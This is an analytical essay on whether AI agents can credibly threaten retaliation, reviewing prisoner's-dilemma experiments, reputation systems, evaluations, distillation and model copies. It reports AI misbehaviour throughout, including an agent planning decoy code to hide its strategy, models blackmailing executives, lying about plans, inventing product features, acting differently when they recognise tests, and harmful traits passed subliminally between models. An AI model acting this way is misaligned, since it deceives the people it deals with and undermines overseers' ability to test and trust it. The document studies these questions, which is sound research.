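One deceptive agent in the Coin Game worked out that its opponent always followed a simple rule, and it wanted a program that would predict the opponent's next move. To hide how the program worked, it planned to include a decoy function and a comment calling the code a "slightly improved greedy heuristic". The program it wrote had neither, and the prediction step was visible under bland names. Even if the agent had followed its plan, a reader could have seen what the program did by running it on test positions.

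Even with full access to a program's code, an opponent may be unable to prove that the program will cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues describe a program that cooperates with everyone except one particular opponent. It searches for a proof that it is facing that opponent, and cooperates if it finds none. DupocBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will, so it has to prove that this search fails, using a proof within DupocBot's own length limit. Nobody knows whether a short enough proof exists. If it doesn't, DupocBot defects against a program that would have cooperated with it.

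### Stated rules and closed models

Developers also publish rules, in ordinary language, about how their models should behave. These rules could cover how a model should respond to threats or cheating, but a partner has little reason to rely on them without a way to check that the model follows them. A company that benefits from deterrence would like partners to think its agents retaliate, even if they don't, while one that wants to reassure customers would like everyone to think its agents are peaceful. If 30% of agents are vengeful, and the companies behind vengeful and meek agents are equally likely to publish the same threat, a partner who reads it should still put the chance that the agent is vengeful at 30%.

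Gao and colleagues' audit illustrates how little people can learn about a running system from published information. When they wrote, only two of the nine companies had disclosed changes that would alter a model's outputs. One of these, Together AI, passed every test, while Perplexity, which had disclosed no such change, failed every one. One of the paper's three authors co-founded Together AI, and the paper says nobody at the company saw the results before publication.

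In the trust game, a believable promise never to retaliate identifies the agent as meek, so the agent must opt out unless a contract or a court gives partners another reason to cooperate.

With open weights, a partner can test a promise of this kind with thousands of simulated betrayals. Many of the most capable models have closed weights. Of the eight models in Lu and colleagues' study, three have public weights, and the five they class as frontier models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, are available only through an interface. One of the tests they compared needs the weights, so it could not run on these five. A partner can still pay for access to a closed model and provoke it, but the company that runs the model can record those provocations and change how the model responds to them before the actual deal.

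## Track records and evaluations

A partner who cannot run a private copy of an agent has to judge it by its past behaviour. The evidence may be a track record of the agent's real dealings or an evaluation of what it did in situations that a tester arranged. Retaliation is hard to sample in either case because it appears only after someone has wronged the agent. A thousand deals in which everyone paid on time are almost no evidence of how the agent would react to a theft.

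### What two reprisals would tell a partner

In an invented example, a vengeful model retaliates after 90% of provocations and a meek one after 10%, perhaps because it sometimes misreads a situation. A partner thinks there is a 20% chance that a certain model is vengeful, or odds of 1 to 4. Each reprisal the partner sees multiplies those odds by nine, because a vengeful model is nine times as likely to retaliate. One reprisal raises the probability from 20% to 69%, and a second raises it to about 95%.

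Restraint is just as informative. Suppose this partner faces the model in the trust game, where a reprisal inflicts 4 units of harm and the partner cooperates only if the chance of one exceeds 25%. Before any evidence, that chance is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26%, so the partner narrowly prefers to cooperate. One forgiven provocation lowers the chance that the model is vengeful to under 3% and the chance of a reprisal to 12%. Defecting is then worth about 1.5, compared with 1 for cooperating.

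A single provocation can therefore settle the partner's choice, but provocations may be rare. If they make up one interaction in 1,000, a partner who has dealt with the agent 50 times has a 95% chance of never having seen one. The partner would need about 3,000 interactions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A widely used model could have a pooled record of a million interactions, which is longer than any person's. That record would contain about 1,000 provocations, enough to estimate the model's rate of retaliation to within about three percentage points.

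Pooling can also hide differences between agents. If half of a model's operators tell their agents always to retaliate and the other half tell them never to, the pooled record shows a retaliation rate of 50%, which is wrong for every agent. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025) argue in their survey *AI Agent Behavioral Science* that behaviour comes from the memory, tools and setting around a model as well as from the model itself. A record filed under the model's name leaves out the memory, tools and setting.

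### Why the record thins out

An agent that deters cheating is rarely provoked, so its track record contains little evidence of whether it would retaliate. Suppose partners cheat a feared agent once in 1,000 deals, by mistake, and an agent that nobody fears once in 20. After 2,000 deals each, the feared agent's record contains about two provocations and the other's about 100. A mimic that acquired a fierce reputation could therefore keep it for a long time, because hardly anyone would test it.

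People rarely provoke an agent they fear. Most of the provocations that do occur are accidents, which even a vengeful agent may forgive, and others come from people who have found a way to avoid reprisal. The agent's record could therefore make it look milder than it would be towards an ordinary cheat.

Selective reporting distorts the record in the other direction. If people report every reprisal but only one in ten forgiven provocations, a model that retaliates against 10% of provocations will seem to retaliate against 53% of them. MJ Rathbun's attack on Scott Shambaugh became widely known because Shambaugh wrote about it. A maintainer would have had little to write about if an agent had quietly accepted a rejection.

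A new model version can make the track record less informative. Suppose the partner who is 95% sure a model is vengeful learns that the operator has switched to a newer version. If the partner sees a 50% chance that the new version kept the old disposition, and would otherwise return to the original estimate of 20%, the new estimate is about 58%.

### What language models do when wronged

Experimenters can stage provocations rather than wait for them. Most have used the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which a wronged player can defect in response. Defecting raises the player's own payoff in that round, so it is not vengefulness as defined here. These experiments show whether a model keeps cooperating after a betrayal, but give little evidence of whether it would sacrifice anything to punish one.

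In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), Akata, Schulz and colleagues had GPT-4 play ten rounds against a program that defected in the first round and then always cooperated. GPT-4 never cooperated again. Akata and colleagues describe it as unforgiving, but greed would produce the same behaviour, since defecting against a player who always cooperates earns the most points. When they told GPT-4 in advance that the other player would defect only once, it defected in every round. When they told it that the other player sometimes made mistakes, it started cooperating again in round 3.

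In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran seven tournaments in which language models played alongside classic strategies such as tit-for-tat. Each match had a fixed probability of ending after every round, and the players knew that probability. In one tournament, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash played one another, a random player and a program that tried to infer its opponent's strategy.

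*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) makes a much larger comparison, covering 25 models and 38 games. It sorts models into types by how often they cooperate after an opponent cooperates and after an opponent defects. "Strict reciprocators", which include most Claude models, cooperate often after cooperation and between about 4% and 9% of the time after a defection. "Grudge-holders", the Gemini 3 models, cooperate after a defection less than 3% of the time. Small OpenAI models such as GPT-5 Nano defect whatever the opponent does. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B cooperates more often after a defection (22.2%) than after cooperation (14.3%).

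The difference between strict reciprocators and grudge-holders is slight. GPT-4.1 counts as a strict reciprocator and Gemini 3 Pro as a grudge-holder, even though GPT-4.1 forgave a smaller share of defections (1.5% versus 2.8%). The nine most advanced models, including these two, played each fixed opponent only once per game, so differences this small may be due to chance.

The newest of these experiments adds apologies. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) told pairs of copies of the same model the result of the last round of a prisoner's dilemma, let each copy apologise, and then asked both for their next move. When one copy had defected against a cooperator, the wronged copy's next move shows how readily the model forgives. The table compares forgiveness rates across the three experiments.

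| Experiment | Wronged model | Opponent | Cooperated in the next round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payne and Alloui-Cros | Claude 3 Haiku | Mostly other language models | 62.6% |
| Payne and Alloui-Cros | GPT-4o mini | Mostly other language models | 47.3% |
| Payne and Alloui-Cros | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Mostly other language models | 9.1% |
| Payne and Alloui-Cros | GPT-4o mini | Mostly classic strategies | 15.5% |
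| Payne and Alloui-Cros | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Mostly classic strategies | 3.4% |
| Affonso | Claude Opus 4.6 | Fixed strategies | 4.5% |
| Affonso | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Fixed strategies | 0.4% |
| Ufeoshi and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8 | A copy that apologised | 76% |
| Ufeoshi and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | A copy that apologised | 66% |
| Ufeoshi and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro | A copy that apologised | 46% |
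| Ufeoshi and colleagues | Mistral Large 3 | A copy that apologised | 21% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro appears twice, with rates of 0.4% and 46%. In one experiment it played ten rounds against fixed strategies, some of which kept defecting, and in the other it faced a single betrayal and an apology. The rate depends on the situation as well as the model, so no single number describes how forgiving Gemini 3.1 Pro is.

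Copies of Claude Opus 4.8 forgave 76% of the time after an apology and 46% without one, but the apologies may not explain much of this difference, because the copies themselves decided when to apologise. Apologies were also a poor guide to what models did next. In all 30 trials where one copy of Mistral Large 3 had cooperated, the other had defected and they had no earlier history, both copies apologised and then both defected. Ufeoshi and colleagues also let agents offer compensation by taking over some of the other's penalty points. After a one-sided defection, apologies with compensation led to mutual cooperation between copies of GPT-5.5 or Gemini, but not between copies of Claude or Mistral. The transfers were a weak test of sincerity, though, because the experiment ended after the next move and the points had no further effect.

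Some models barely react to mistreatment, so an opponent could cheat them repeatedly. In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested five small open-weight models over 30 rounds against programs designed either to be generous or to extort. Three "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, cooperated on average 49 percentage points less often after being exploited than after mutual cooperation. Two ordinary instruction-following models cooperated on average 7 points more often after exploitation, and one of them, Llama-3.1-8B, cooperated 28 points more often.

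Only one of these recent experiments comes close to showing an agent retaliate at a loss to itself. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), an agent that chooses *x* against an opponent's *y* earns, in effect, (15 − *y* − *x*)*x*. In round 6, the experimenters raised the opponent's choice to 5.625. The agent's best reply was about 4.69, but it chose 5. Choosing 5 instead lowered its own payoff by about 0.1 and, if the opponent's payoff follows the same formula, the opponent's by about 1.8. When the opponent dropped to 2.5 in the next round, the agent returned to 3.75, the choice that earns both players the most if both make the same choice.

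The paper treats the choice of 5 as punishment. But 5 is also what each player would choose if both were selfish, so the agent may just have given the textbook answer. It also had more rounds to play and may have been trying to influence the opponent's later choices. In the final round, when there were no later choices to influence, an agent chose its exact best reply.

### Do the profiles last?

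Across the three experiments in the table, Claude models were usually more forgiving than Gemini models of the same period. Payne and Alloui-Cros also found that GPT-4o mini forgave more often than Gemini 2.5 Flash in every tournament where they compared the two. A partner could put some trust in rankings like these, but much less in any particular rate, since GPT-4o mini's forgiveness rate rose from 15.5% to 47.3% when most of its opponents were other language models.

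Superficial changes to a prompt may not change a model's profile. GPT-4 still refused to forgive when Akata and colleagues reordered and relabelled its options and changed the payoffs from points to dollars or coins. Changes in meaning matter more, as the remark about mistakes showed. When Jung and colleagues added one sentence to Qwen3-8B's prompt, reminding it that the best move in one round may not give the highest total, the gap between its cooperation with generous and with extorting opponents grew from 53 to 80 percentage points, while its reaction to a betrayal stayed about the same. The language of the prompt can also matter. In *Can LLMs effectively provide game-theoretic-based scenarios for cybersecurity?* (2025), some GPT-4o players cooperated more in French than in Arabic or Mandarin.

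Cooperation rates can change greatly between model versions. Affonso measured cooperation of 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini, 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini and 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% to 56.8% over a few generations. OpenAI's drop was in its small models, and the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. Anthropic's four most advanced models stayed between 69.0% and 71.5%. Retaliation rates would not necessarily change along with these overall cooperation rates. Affonso had planned to vary cover stories, goals and personalities but did not do so at scale, so the figures describe behaviour under one style of prompt.

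A model's size can change whom it punishes. In the public goods game of *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, where players paid into a shared pot, most agents punished high contributors, but the 32-billion-parameter version punished low contributors. The paper treats this as a secondary observation because there was no clear trend across sizes.

Someone with access to a model's internal activations can change its dispositions without retraining it. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) describes finding a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to forgiveness and steering the model along it. Another model rated the resulting answers as more forgiving in every game tested, including a trust game with an earlier betrayal. Steering in the opposite direction had mixed results and sometimes also made the answers more forgiving. An operator who hosts an open-weight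 model could use this method to make an agent with a record of fierce retaliation more forgiving.

### Reputation among agents

A reputation system lets a partner learn from other people's dealings with an agent. Language models respond to such information. Jung and colleagues gave models a stranger's public score, from −5 to 5, with a short history that matched it. The reasoning models cooperated 53 percentage points more often with high scorers than with low scorers, and the instruction-following models 37 points more often.

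The models also cooperated more often when told that future opponents would see their choice than when told it was anonymous. The difference was about 12 percentage points for reasoning models and about 4 for instruction-following models. In private, the reasoning models sometimes defected more against strangers with a perfect score than against those one point below. A track record includes only recorded conduct, which may be better than the rest.

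Marketplaces illustrate how such a system might work for commercial agents. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a platform on which language models write product listings. Under competitive pressure, the models invented product features in 63% to 80% of listings, despite an instruction to be honest. The platform cannot check the claims and sees only complaints, some of them mistaken. The paper's scoring rule ignores complaints below the level that honest sellers attract by accident, and penalises the rest more heavily when the seller has a high rating.

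The simulation assumes that people look less closely at sellers they trust, and the heavier penalty makes up for this. Under its settings, a misled buyer is about 4.6 times as likely to complain about the lowest-rated seller as about the highest-rated one. A good reputation therefore hides bad conduct, much as a fierce reputation deters the provocations that would test it. The sellers lied less once lying reduced their sales, but they needed a note after each fall in their score reminding them to reconsider what might have caused it. Just stating the scoring rule in their prompts did not produce the same self-correcting reasoning.

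A complaint score of this kind would work against revenge. A partner who cheats an agent and suffers 4 units of harm in retaliation can still complain, and the score would not show that the partner cheated first. Lost sales would add to the cost of retaliating. If they raised *c* in the trust game from 0.5 to 0.7, a truster with *v* = 0.6 would no longer deter anyone. To support deterrence, the record would have to show provocations as well as reprisals, and somebody would have to judge which was which.

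Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026), in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, tested a record more relevant to deterrence. Their agents compete for industry and military power and can declare attacks in advance. In some runs, they can also see how often their neighbours' past declarations matched their actions, which is what someone would want to know when deciding whether to believe a threat. The agents lied about their plans even without permission, and explicit permission mainly led to more bluffing and diversion. Giving them the record, together with information about the state of the environment, reduced damage to a shared resource. That result concerns conservation, so it does not show that threats became more believable.

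All of these scores come from experiments. There seems to be no shared record of how commercial agents treat the people who wrong them that a partner could consult before a deal. Affonso says no current framework for deploying models tracks or guarantees the stability of their strategic behaviour from one version to the next. A useful record would need to link each incident to a lasting identity and to the model version and instructions in use at the time, which an operator may prefer to keep secret.

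### Tests for retaliation

Provocations are rare in ordinary use, but evaluations can stage them. In the earlier example, 1,000 staged betrayals supply as many provocations as a million ordinary interactions. Few evaluations look for revenge, however. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) tests how models behave under pressure, using 904 scenarios that human raters judged realistic. Its categories are honesty, safety, non-manipulation, robustness, corrigibility (accepting correction) and scheming, with none for retaliation.

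Several tests measure behavior similar to vengeance, mostly harm that a model does to get something. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) sets a model's goal against eighteen harms of graded severity, such as threatening to expose a person's affair unless they comply with a demand, or disabling a hospital's patient-monitoring system for an hour. Some versions state the harm, while others leave the model to infer it from the facts. According to *Good Models, Bad Choices*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, a team from Anthropic and several other institutions made leading models choose between abandoning their mission and misbehaving, and some blackmailed executives. *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, simulates models working inside an AI company.

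In each of these tests the model has something to protect or a task to undermine. A model that blackmails an executive to save its mission is acting for a future benefit, and it might do nothing once the mission was lost. A vengeful model would be harmless until wronged, then dangerous even with nothing left to save. Passing or failing these tests is therefore weak evidence of whether a model is vengeful.

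*The Pain Axis* (2026) describes a direction in models' activations that responds to harm directed at the model but not to suffering that the model sees in a user. The larger models in the study almost never chose options that would harm the user, but they often did when the experimenters steered them along this direction, even when the harmful option offered them nothing in return. The steered models also chose to delete their own weights, which revenge does not explain well. The paper interprets the effect as a breakdown in the avoidance of harm. Because the experimenters induced the effect by steering, not through anything the user did, the study does not show that an injury would have the same effect.

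The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* lists concrete tests for spite among the work still to do, and calls for research into punishment policies that preserve deterrence without encouraging vengefulness. A test of revenge could use the trust game. The model would play the truster in a last meeting that nobody else will hear about, so punishing a betrayal could not benefit it later. In a control group, the partners would cooperate, so harming them would be spite rather than revenge.

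The tester would also vary the cost of doing harm. In Friedman and Singh's model, a truster inflicts *v*/*c* units of harm, so one who inflicts 4 units when *c* is 0.5 and 2 units when *c* is 1 has a *v* of 2. An AI model that inflicts the same harm at every cost is probably following a rule. The tester would still have to give the AI model something it treats as worth keeping, and the points in *Outraged AI* may not meet that condition.

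### Why behaviour under test may not carry over

A model may act differently in a test because it recognises that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. In a 2026 account of its misalignment audits, Anthropic warns of this possibility and says its estimates of how often a behaviour occurs are only a rough guide. Its auditors search for failures and often tailor the details of scenarios to the models they are working with, so a low rate in another model may mean only that nobody found a scenario that would provoke the behaviour.

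A model's ability to recognise tests can greatly lower its measured rate of retaliation. Suppose a test finds that a model retaliates in 10% of provocations. If the model recognises 60% of the tests and never retaliates in those, its rate in the rest is 0.10/0.40 = 25%, which is the threshold for deterring a partner when *v* is 2. Testing could also overstate the rate, because a model may retaliate freely if it treats a scenario as a game in which nobody gets hurt.

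Familiar games are especially easy to recognise. *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4o identified a repeated prisoner's dilemma from its rules without being told what it was. The experimenters then changed the payoffs to make mutual defection better for both players, with one year in prison each instead of three for mutual cooperation. GPT-4o still cooperated in the first round 30% of the time when it answered at once and 65% when it reasoned first. For Mistral-Nemo, the figures were 100% and 85%. The models were partly responding to the familiar game rather than the new payoffs. A model's forgiveness in the standard prisoner's dilemma may likewise reflect writing about tit-for-tat more than how the model would treat a supplier who did not deliver.

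Even when a model does not recognize a test, the test has the same gaps as a private copy of the model. It can miss undetectable deviations, and it leaves out the operator's prompt and tools. A test without real consequences also leaves out incentives, and the sellers in Yang and colleagues' marketplace behaved differently once their sales depended on how they acted.

### Who gains from looking vengeful and who from looking mild

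A test result showing that an agent retaliates benefits its operator in both the trust game and the ultimatum game, but it benefits the other side only in the trust game. In either game, the operator might prefer a model that retaliates when tested but never in practice, which is the mimic's strategy.

A developer has reasons to want evaluations to show that its models are not vengeful. Its customers include the people its models deal with, and few of them would choose an assistant known for revenge. Regulators and safety testers are also likely to treat a reprisal as a failure. But reliable evidence that an agent is mild also helps anyone who plans to cheat it.

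If developers screen out models that retaliate in tests, they may lose the deterrent and keep some of the reprisals. Suppose 300 of 1,000 models are vengeful and the rest are meek. Partners who cannot tell them apart cooperate, because 30% is above the 25% threshold for deterrence. A test then removes three quarters of the vengeful models and, by mistake, 5% of the meek ones. That leaves 75 vengeful models among 740, or about 10%, so partners now do better to cheat. The remaining vengeful models did not retaliate when tested, so nobody expects their reprisals.

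*Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* raises the concern that competitors with bad aims may offer worse deals to AI systems with good aims if those systems seem less spiteful. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects this effect to be fairly small, partly because other agents may not know enough about what shapes an AI system's preferences to react to a change in them. Better evaluations would weaken that reason, since competitors would learn from published results which systems will accept a bad deal.

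It matters who runs the test because many parties have an interest in the result. In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran some of their own alignment evaluations on each other's leading public models and published the findings. A competitor has less reason than the developer to make a model look mild, but it might have a reason to make the model look dangerous. A partner would therefore learn most from results on which the developer and the competitor agree.

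## Copies, fine-tuned versions and other relatives

A partner who has no record of a particular agent may still know how its relatives behave. If an agent that runs on the same model once ruined a supplier for cheating, the partner has some reason to expect the same from this one. That reason is stronger the more closely the two agents are related.

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* that two language-model agents are exact copies only if they share the base model, the numerical precision of its weights, the surrounding software and the instructions. Two companies that build agents on the same model will usually give them different instructions, so exact copies are rarer than they seem. A fine-tuned version starts from another model's weights and trains further. A distilled model, or student, learns from text that another model, its teacher,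 produced. The most distant relatives share only some of their training data.

### What fine-tuning and distillation pass on

A little fine-tuning can give a model a tendency that its ancestor never showed. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B on 90 examples, each of which answered a question by naming the owl. The original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers to questions about choosing an animal, and the fine-tuned versions mentioned them every time. A vengeful disposition may be harder to add or remove than a fondness for owls, but a partner cannot assume that a company's agent is as vengeful or as forgiving as its ancestor.

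Distillation can pass on traits that never appear in the training text. Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect and called it subliminal learning. In their main experiments, a teacher model with a preference, such as a favourite animal, continues lists of numbers. A student model trained on those lists often acquires the preference, even though a filter has removed everything except the numbers. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, confirmed the effect but found that it varies greatly. Ministral 8B showed almost none of it, and Qwen2.5-7B became less likely to name elephants, dogs and tigers after learning from teachers that preferred them.

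Harmful tendencies can spread in the same way. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) instructed a teacher model to be evil and trained student models on its number lists. Students trained on more lists gave unsafe answers to open questions more often. They began their answers to harmful requests with a refusal about as often as before, so a test of refusals would have missed the change.

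The table compares how often models showed a trait with and without the teacher's influence. The last row comes from *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), which reports failed attempts to pass traits between two model families, Qwen and OLMo, in both directions.

| Experiment | Relation to the source of the trait | Trait | Without influence | With influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
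| Vo and colleagues | Fine-tuned directly | Mentions owls | 0% | 100% |
| Vo and colleagues | Student, same base model | Mentions owls | 0% | 55.6% |
| Vo and colleagues | Tenth student in a chain, same base model | Mentions owls | 0% | 21.1% |
| van der Weijden and colleagues | Student, same base model | Names Donald Trump | 0.06% | 78% |
| Dong and colleagues | Student, same base model, 40,000 lists | Unsafe answers | 2.0% | 33.7% |
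| *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* | Student, different base model | Names cats | 1.5% | 1.7% |

Suppose a taste for revenge faded along a chain of students as the owl preference did, and the first teacher always retaliated. Defecting on the first student would earn a partner 2 − 4 × 0.556 = −0.22, so the partner would cooperate. Defecting on the tenth student would earn 2 − 4 × 0.211 = 1.16, so the partner would defect. The owl preference may have lasted unusually long in the real chains, because Vo and colleagues chose two of their three teachers for producing a lot of usable data.

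Student models often acquire something close to the teacher's trait rather than the trait itself. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that a teacher that preferred emerald could raise a student's preference for green more than for emerald. In 678 of 900 cases, another trait increased more than the teacher's own. By analogy, a vengeful teacher might produce a student that is hostile to everyone. Such a student would deter less, because its partners could not avoid harm by cooperating.

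Revenge is also conditional on a wrong, and conditional traits seem harder to pass on. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) used teacher models that refused almost every request containing a hidden trigger. Students trained on the teachers' text inherited broader abilities but little of this behaviour. Students trained on the probabilities that the teacher gave to each possible word inherited substantially more of it. A student's training text may therefore need to include the teacher's reactions to betrayal before the student learns to retaliate.

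A trait that a student has inherited may not show in its answers. When Vo and colleagues removed the default system prompt, the tenth students stopped mentioning owls, but their internal activations still leaned towards the teachers'. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) report a similar dependence on context in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. One of their students named wolves in 50.4% of answers with the system prompt it had seen in training and in 12.9% without it, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model. They also found that the effect disappears when training adjusts all of a model's weights instead of a small add-on (a LoRA adapter), so it may not occur with every commercial training method.

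### Does the base model have to match?

According to Vo and colleagues, traits passed between models in Cloud's experiments only when teacher and student shared a base model or behaved alike. The failure between OLMo and Qwen supports this, but Dong and colleagues found that traits can transfer between families, though more weakly and noisily, and that the transfer grows with the amount of data. In one test, they told a Qwen teacher that it was GPT, removed all model names from the lists it wrote, and trained a student from Google's Gemma family on them. After 100,000 lists, the student ranked GPT as its most likely identity. A different base model therefore makes inheritance less likely but does not rule it out.

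Even models with no such link can resemble each other. Kundu and colleagues compared five models from four developers on questions about moral dilemmas, personality and decision theory, and found similarity scores between 62% and 99%. Agreement was much lower on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions that models often get wrong. Kundu and colleagues also cite research that found similar errors in different companies' models.

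However, questionnaire answers are weak evidence about reprisals. In Ufeoshi and colleagues' experiment with apologies, the leading models differed widely in how often they forgave a betrayal, so a partner who treated them all as one type would misjudge many of them.

### Detecting a family tie

A partner has to identify an agent's relatives before they can use what they know about those relatives. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) counts a model as derived from another if someone made it by altering the other's weights, for example by fine-tuning them or lowering their precision. The person checking whether a model is derived from another usually owns the original but can only send questions to the model they suspect.

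*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) divides methods for tracing a model's origin into watermarks, which the developer plants in the model before release, and fingerprints, which are features the model already has. Some fingerprinting methods require the suspect model's weights, such as the one in *Who Built This Model?* (2026), which looks for spectral patterns in them. Others require only the model's answers.

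*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) compares models' answers to test whether one is derived from another, because a fine-tuned model's outputs often stay close to its parent's. It reports a precision of 90–95% (the share of flagged models that really are derived from the parent) and a recall of 80–90% (the share of derived models that the test finds).

Precision, the share of flagged models that are relatives, depends on how common relatives are among the models tested. Suppose a test flags 85% of derived models and 7% of unrelated ones. If half of the candidates are derived, about 92% of the flagged models are relatives. If only one candidate in 20 is derived, the figure falls to 39%. A partner who tests every agent they meet could therefore wrongly identify many as relatives, even with a test that did well in the laboratory.

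*Stemma* (2026) warns that fingerprints can also fail because many rely on particular responses, which may change with the prompt, the deployment or further training. Its method sorts outputs into a limited set of decisions and compares models' patterns of decisions. The paper reports that this distinguishes related models from unrelated ones more consistently than earlier methods. *Provable Model Provenance Set* adds that many detectors use rules of thumb with no statistical guarantee.

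Tests for altered weights are not designed to find students, because a Gemma model that learned from Qwen's outputs does not have weights derived from Qwen's. A watermark in the teacher's text may help. Vo and colleagues describe work by Sander and others in which a student retained a faint trace of such a watermark, which a purpose-built test could detect. But reading the training data may not reveal a hidden trait. When van der Weijden and colleagues trained a classifier to tell a biased teacher's number lists from ordinary ones, its AUC was 0.53, barely better than guessing (0.50).

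A more basic problem is that a disposition may not survive fine-tuning, even though a good fingerprint does. A detector could correctly trace an agent to a model known for revenge after fine-tuning on 90 examples had changed the agent's disposition. A partner can use lineage to choose which record to start from, but still has to discount that record for any later changes.

### One reprisal, many copies

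A single episode with one copy can settle what partners expect of all its close copies. In the earlier example, one forgiven provocation was enough to make a partner switch from cooperating to cheating. If news of the episode spreads, every partner of every copy can do the same.

Suppose one company runs 1,000 copies as trusters, and each has one more deal to make. A partner betrays one copy, and everyone hears how the copy responds. If it retaliates, the company loses 2 units. If it forgives, the other partners plan to defect, so the remaining copies opt out and the company loses about 1,000 units of future cooperation, or about one per deal. The company therefore gains by retaliating if more than two deals depend on the response.

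Even without a taste for revenge, a company that cared only about profit would order the reprisal as an investment, much as a selfish player punishes in a repeated game. This also makes vengefulness harder to identify in AI systems, because a copy's reprisal in its last meeting might still deter the partners of other copies, if they hear of it.

The incentive changes if 1,000 different companies each run one copy. A company whose agent has been betrayed would lose 2 by retaliating and only 1 by letting the reputation collapse, so it forgives. The other 999 then lose their deterrent. The reputation is a public good in this case, like the villages' reputation for fierceness in Friedman and Singh's account. A developer could train the model to retaliate, but each company would still gain by telling its own agent not to.

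A shared reputation can also harm well-behaved copies. If partners gain 1 unit by cooperating but come to believe that the copies inflict 4 units of harm on 30% of those who cooperate, their expected payoff from cooperating is 1 − 4 × 0.3 = −0.2. Refusing to deal yields 0, so partners avoid every copy. An agent that attacks one innocent customer may therefore harm the other copies more than an agent that forgives one cheat.

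### When copies meet each other

Copies of a popular model will often deal with one another. This is assortative matching, described earlier for people who meet others like themselves. Selection then favours dispositions that do well when both sides have them, whether or not they deter anyone.

This works against revenge that also harms the avenger. In the earlier example, a vengeful truster lost an average of 0.095 per meeting by punishing accidental defections. When the partner is a copy, the truster's lineage also bears the 4 units of harm from each reprisal, which raises its average loss to 0.285. A lineage whose members cooperate with each other without being threatened would avoid these losses.

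Copies that are selfish as partners still need the threat of retaliation, because without it they would cheat each other and trust would break down. A developer could make such a lineage either vengeful or trustworthy. The more often its copies meet, the better trustworthiness does compared with vengefulness.

### Agents that see only how similar they are

In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022) model agents that know nothing about each other except a number measuring how different they are. Two people each choose a policy that determines what their agent does when it receives the number.

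In the worked example, a prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Each agent has a threshold and sees a number equal to the difference between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each agent. It cooperates only if that number is no higher than its own threshold.

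Cooperating gives the other player 3, and defecting gives oneself 1. If both thresholds are 1, the difference never exceeds them, so both agents always cooperate and each player gets 3. Suppose one player lowers their agent's threshold to 0.9 so that it sometimes defects. The difference is now 0.1 plus noise. The altered agent cooperates if the noise is at most 0.8 (80% of the time), and its opponent cooperates if the noise is at most 0.9 (90% of the time). The player who lowered the threshold therefore averages 0.9 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.9, which is less than the 3 they would have got by leaving it at 1. Two agents that always defect are also in equilibrium.

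Their main theorem is that, in two-player games generally, any outcome that gives each player at least their minmax payoff can be an equilibrium for some measure of difference. Players who see only this one number can therefore support the same set of outcomes as players who can read each other's code. A second theorem applies to a class of symmetric games that includes this prisoner's dilemma. In these games, the best equilibria give both players the same payoff if the measure treats both players alike, is lowest between copies and reveals little when it is high.

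Learning to cooperate was harder. In a more complex prisoner's dilemma, neural networks that only learned to respond to each other ended in mutual defection in essentially all 26 runs. When Oesterheld and colleagues first trained each network to do well against its own copy and against random opponents, 26 of 28 runs reached partial cooperation. The average score was about −2.77, where mutual defection earned −5 and full cooperation −1.

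These agents do not need to be vengeful, since they respond to difference by defecting, which raises their own payoff in that round. Similarity can thus provide some deterrence in games where withdrawing cooperation is enough. But the similarity measure must detect changes that affect cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues give the example of agents that know only that they belong to the same model family. If an operator could instruct an agent to defect without changing that signal, the deviation would be undetectable and the prisoner's dilemma would return to mutual defection.

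### Do language models favour their own copies?

*The AI in the Mirror* (2025) had language models play a repeated game in which they contributed to a common pool. Some were told that they were playing against themselves, and others that they were playing "another AI agent". This changed contributions in five or six of the nine combinations of prompts, but the direction depended on the instructions. In the first study, most models contributed less when playing a supposed copy if told to act for the collective, and more if told to be selfish. In a later study, in which four copies of a model actually played each other, Claude Sonnet 4 contributed more under every prompt when told that it was playing against itself.

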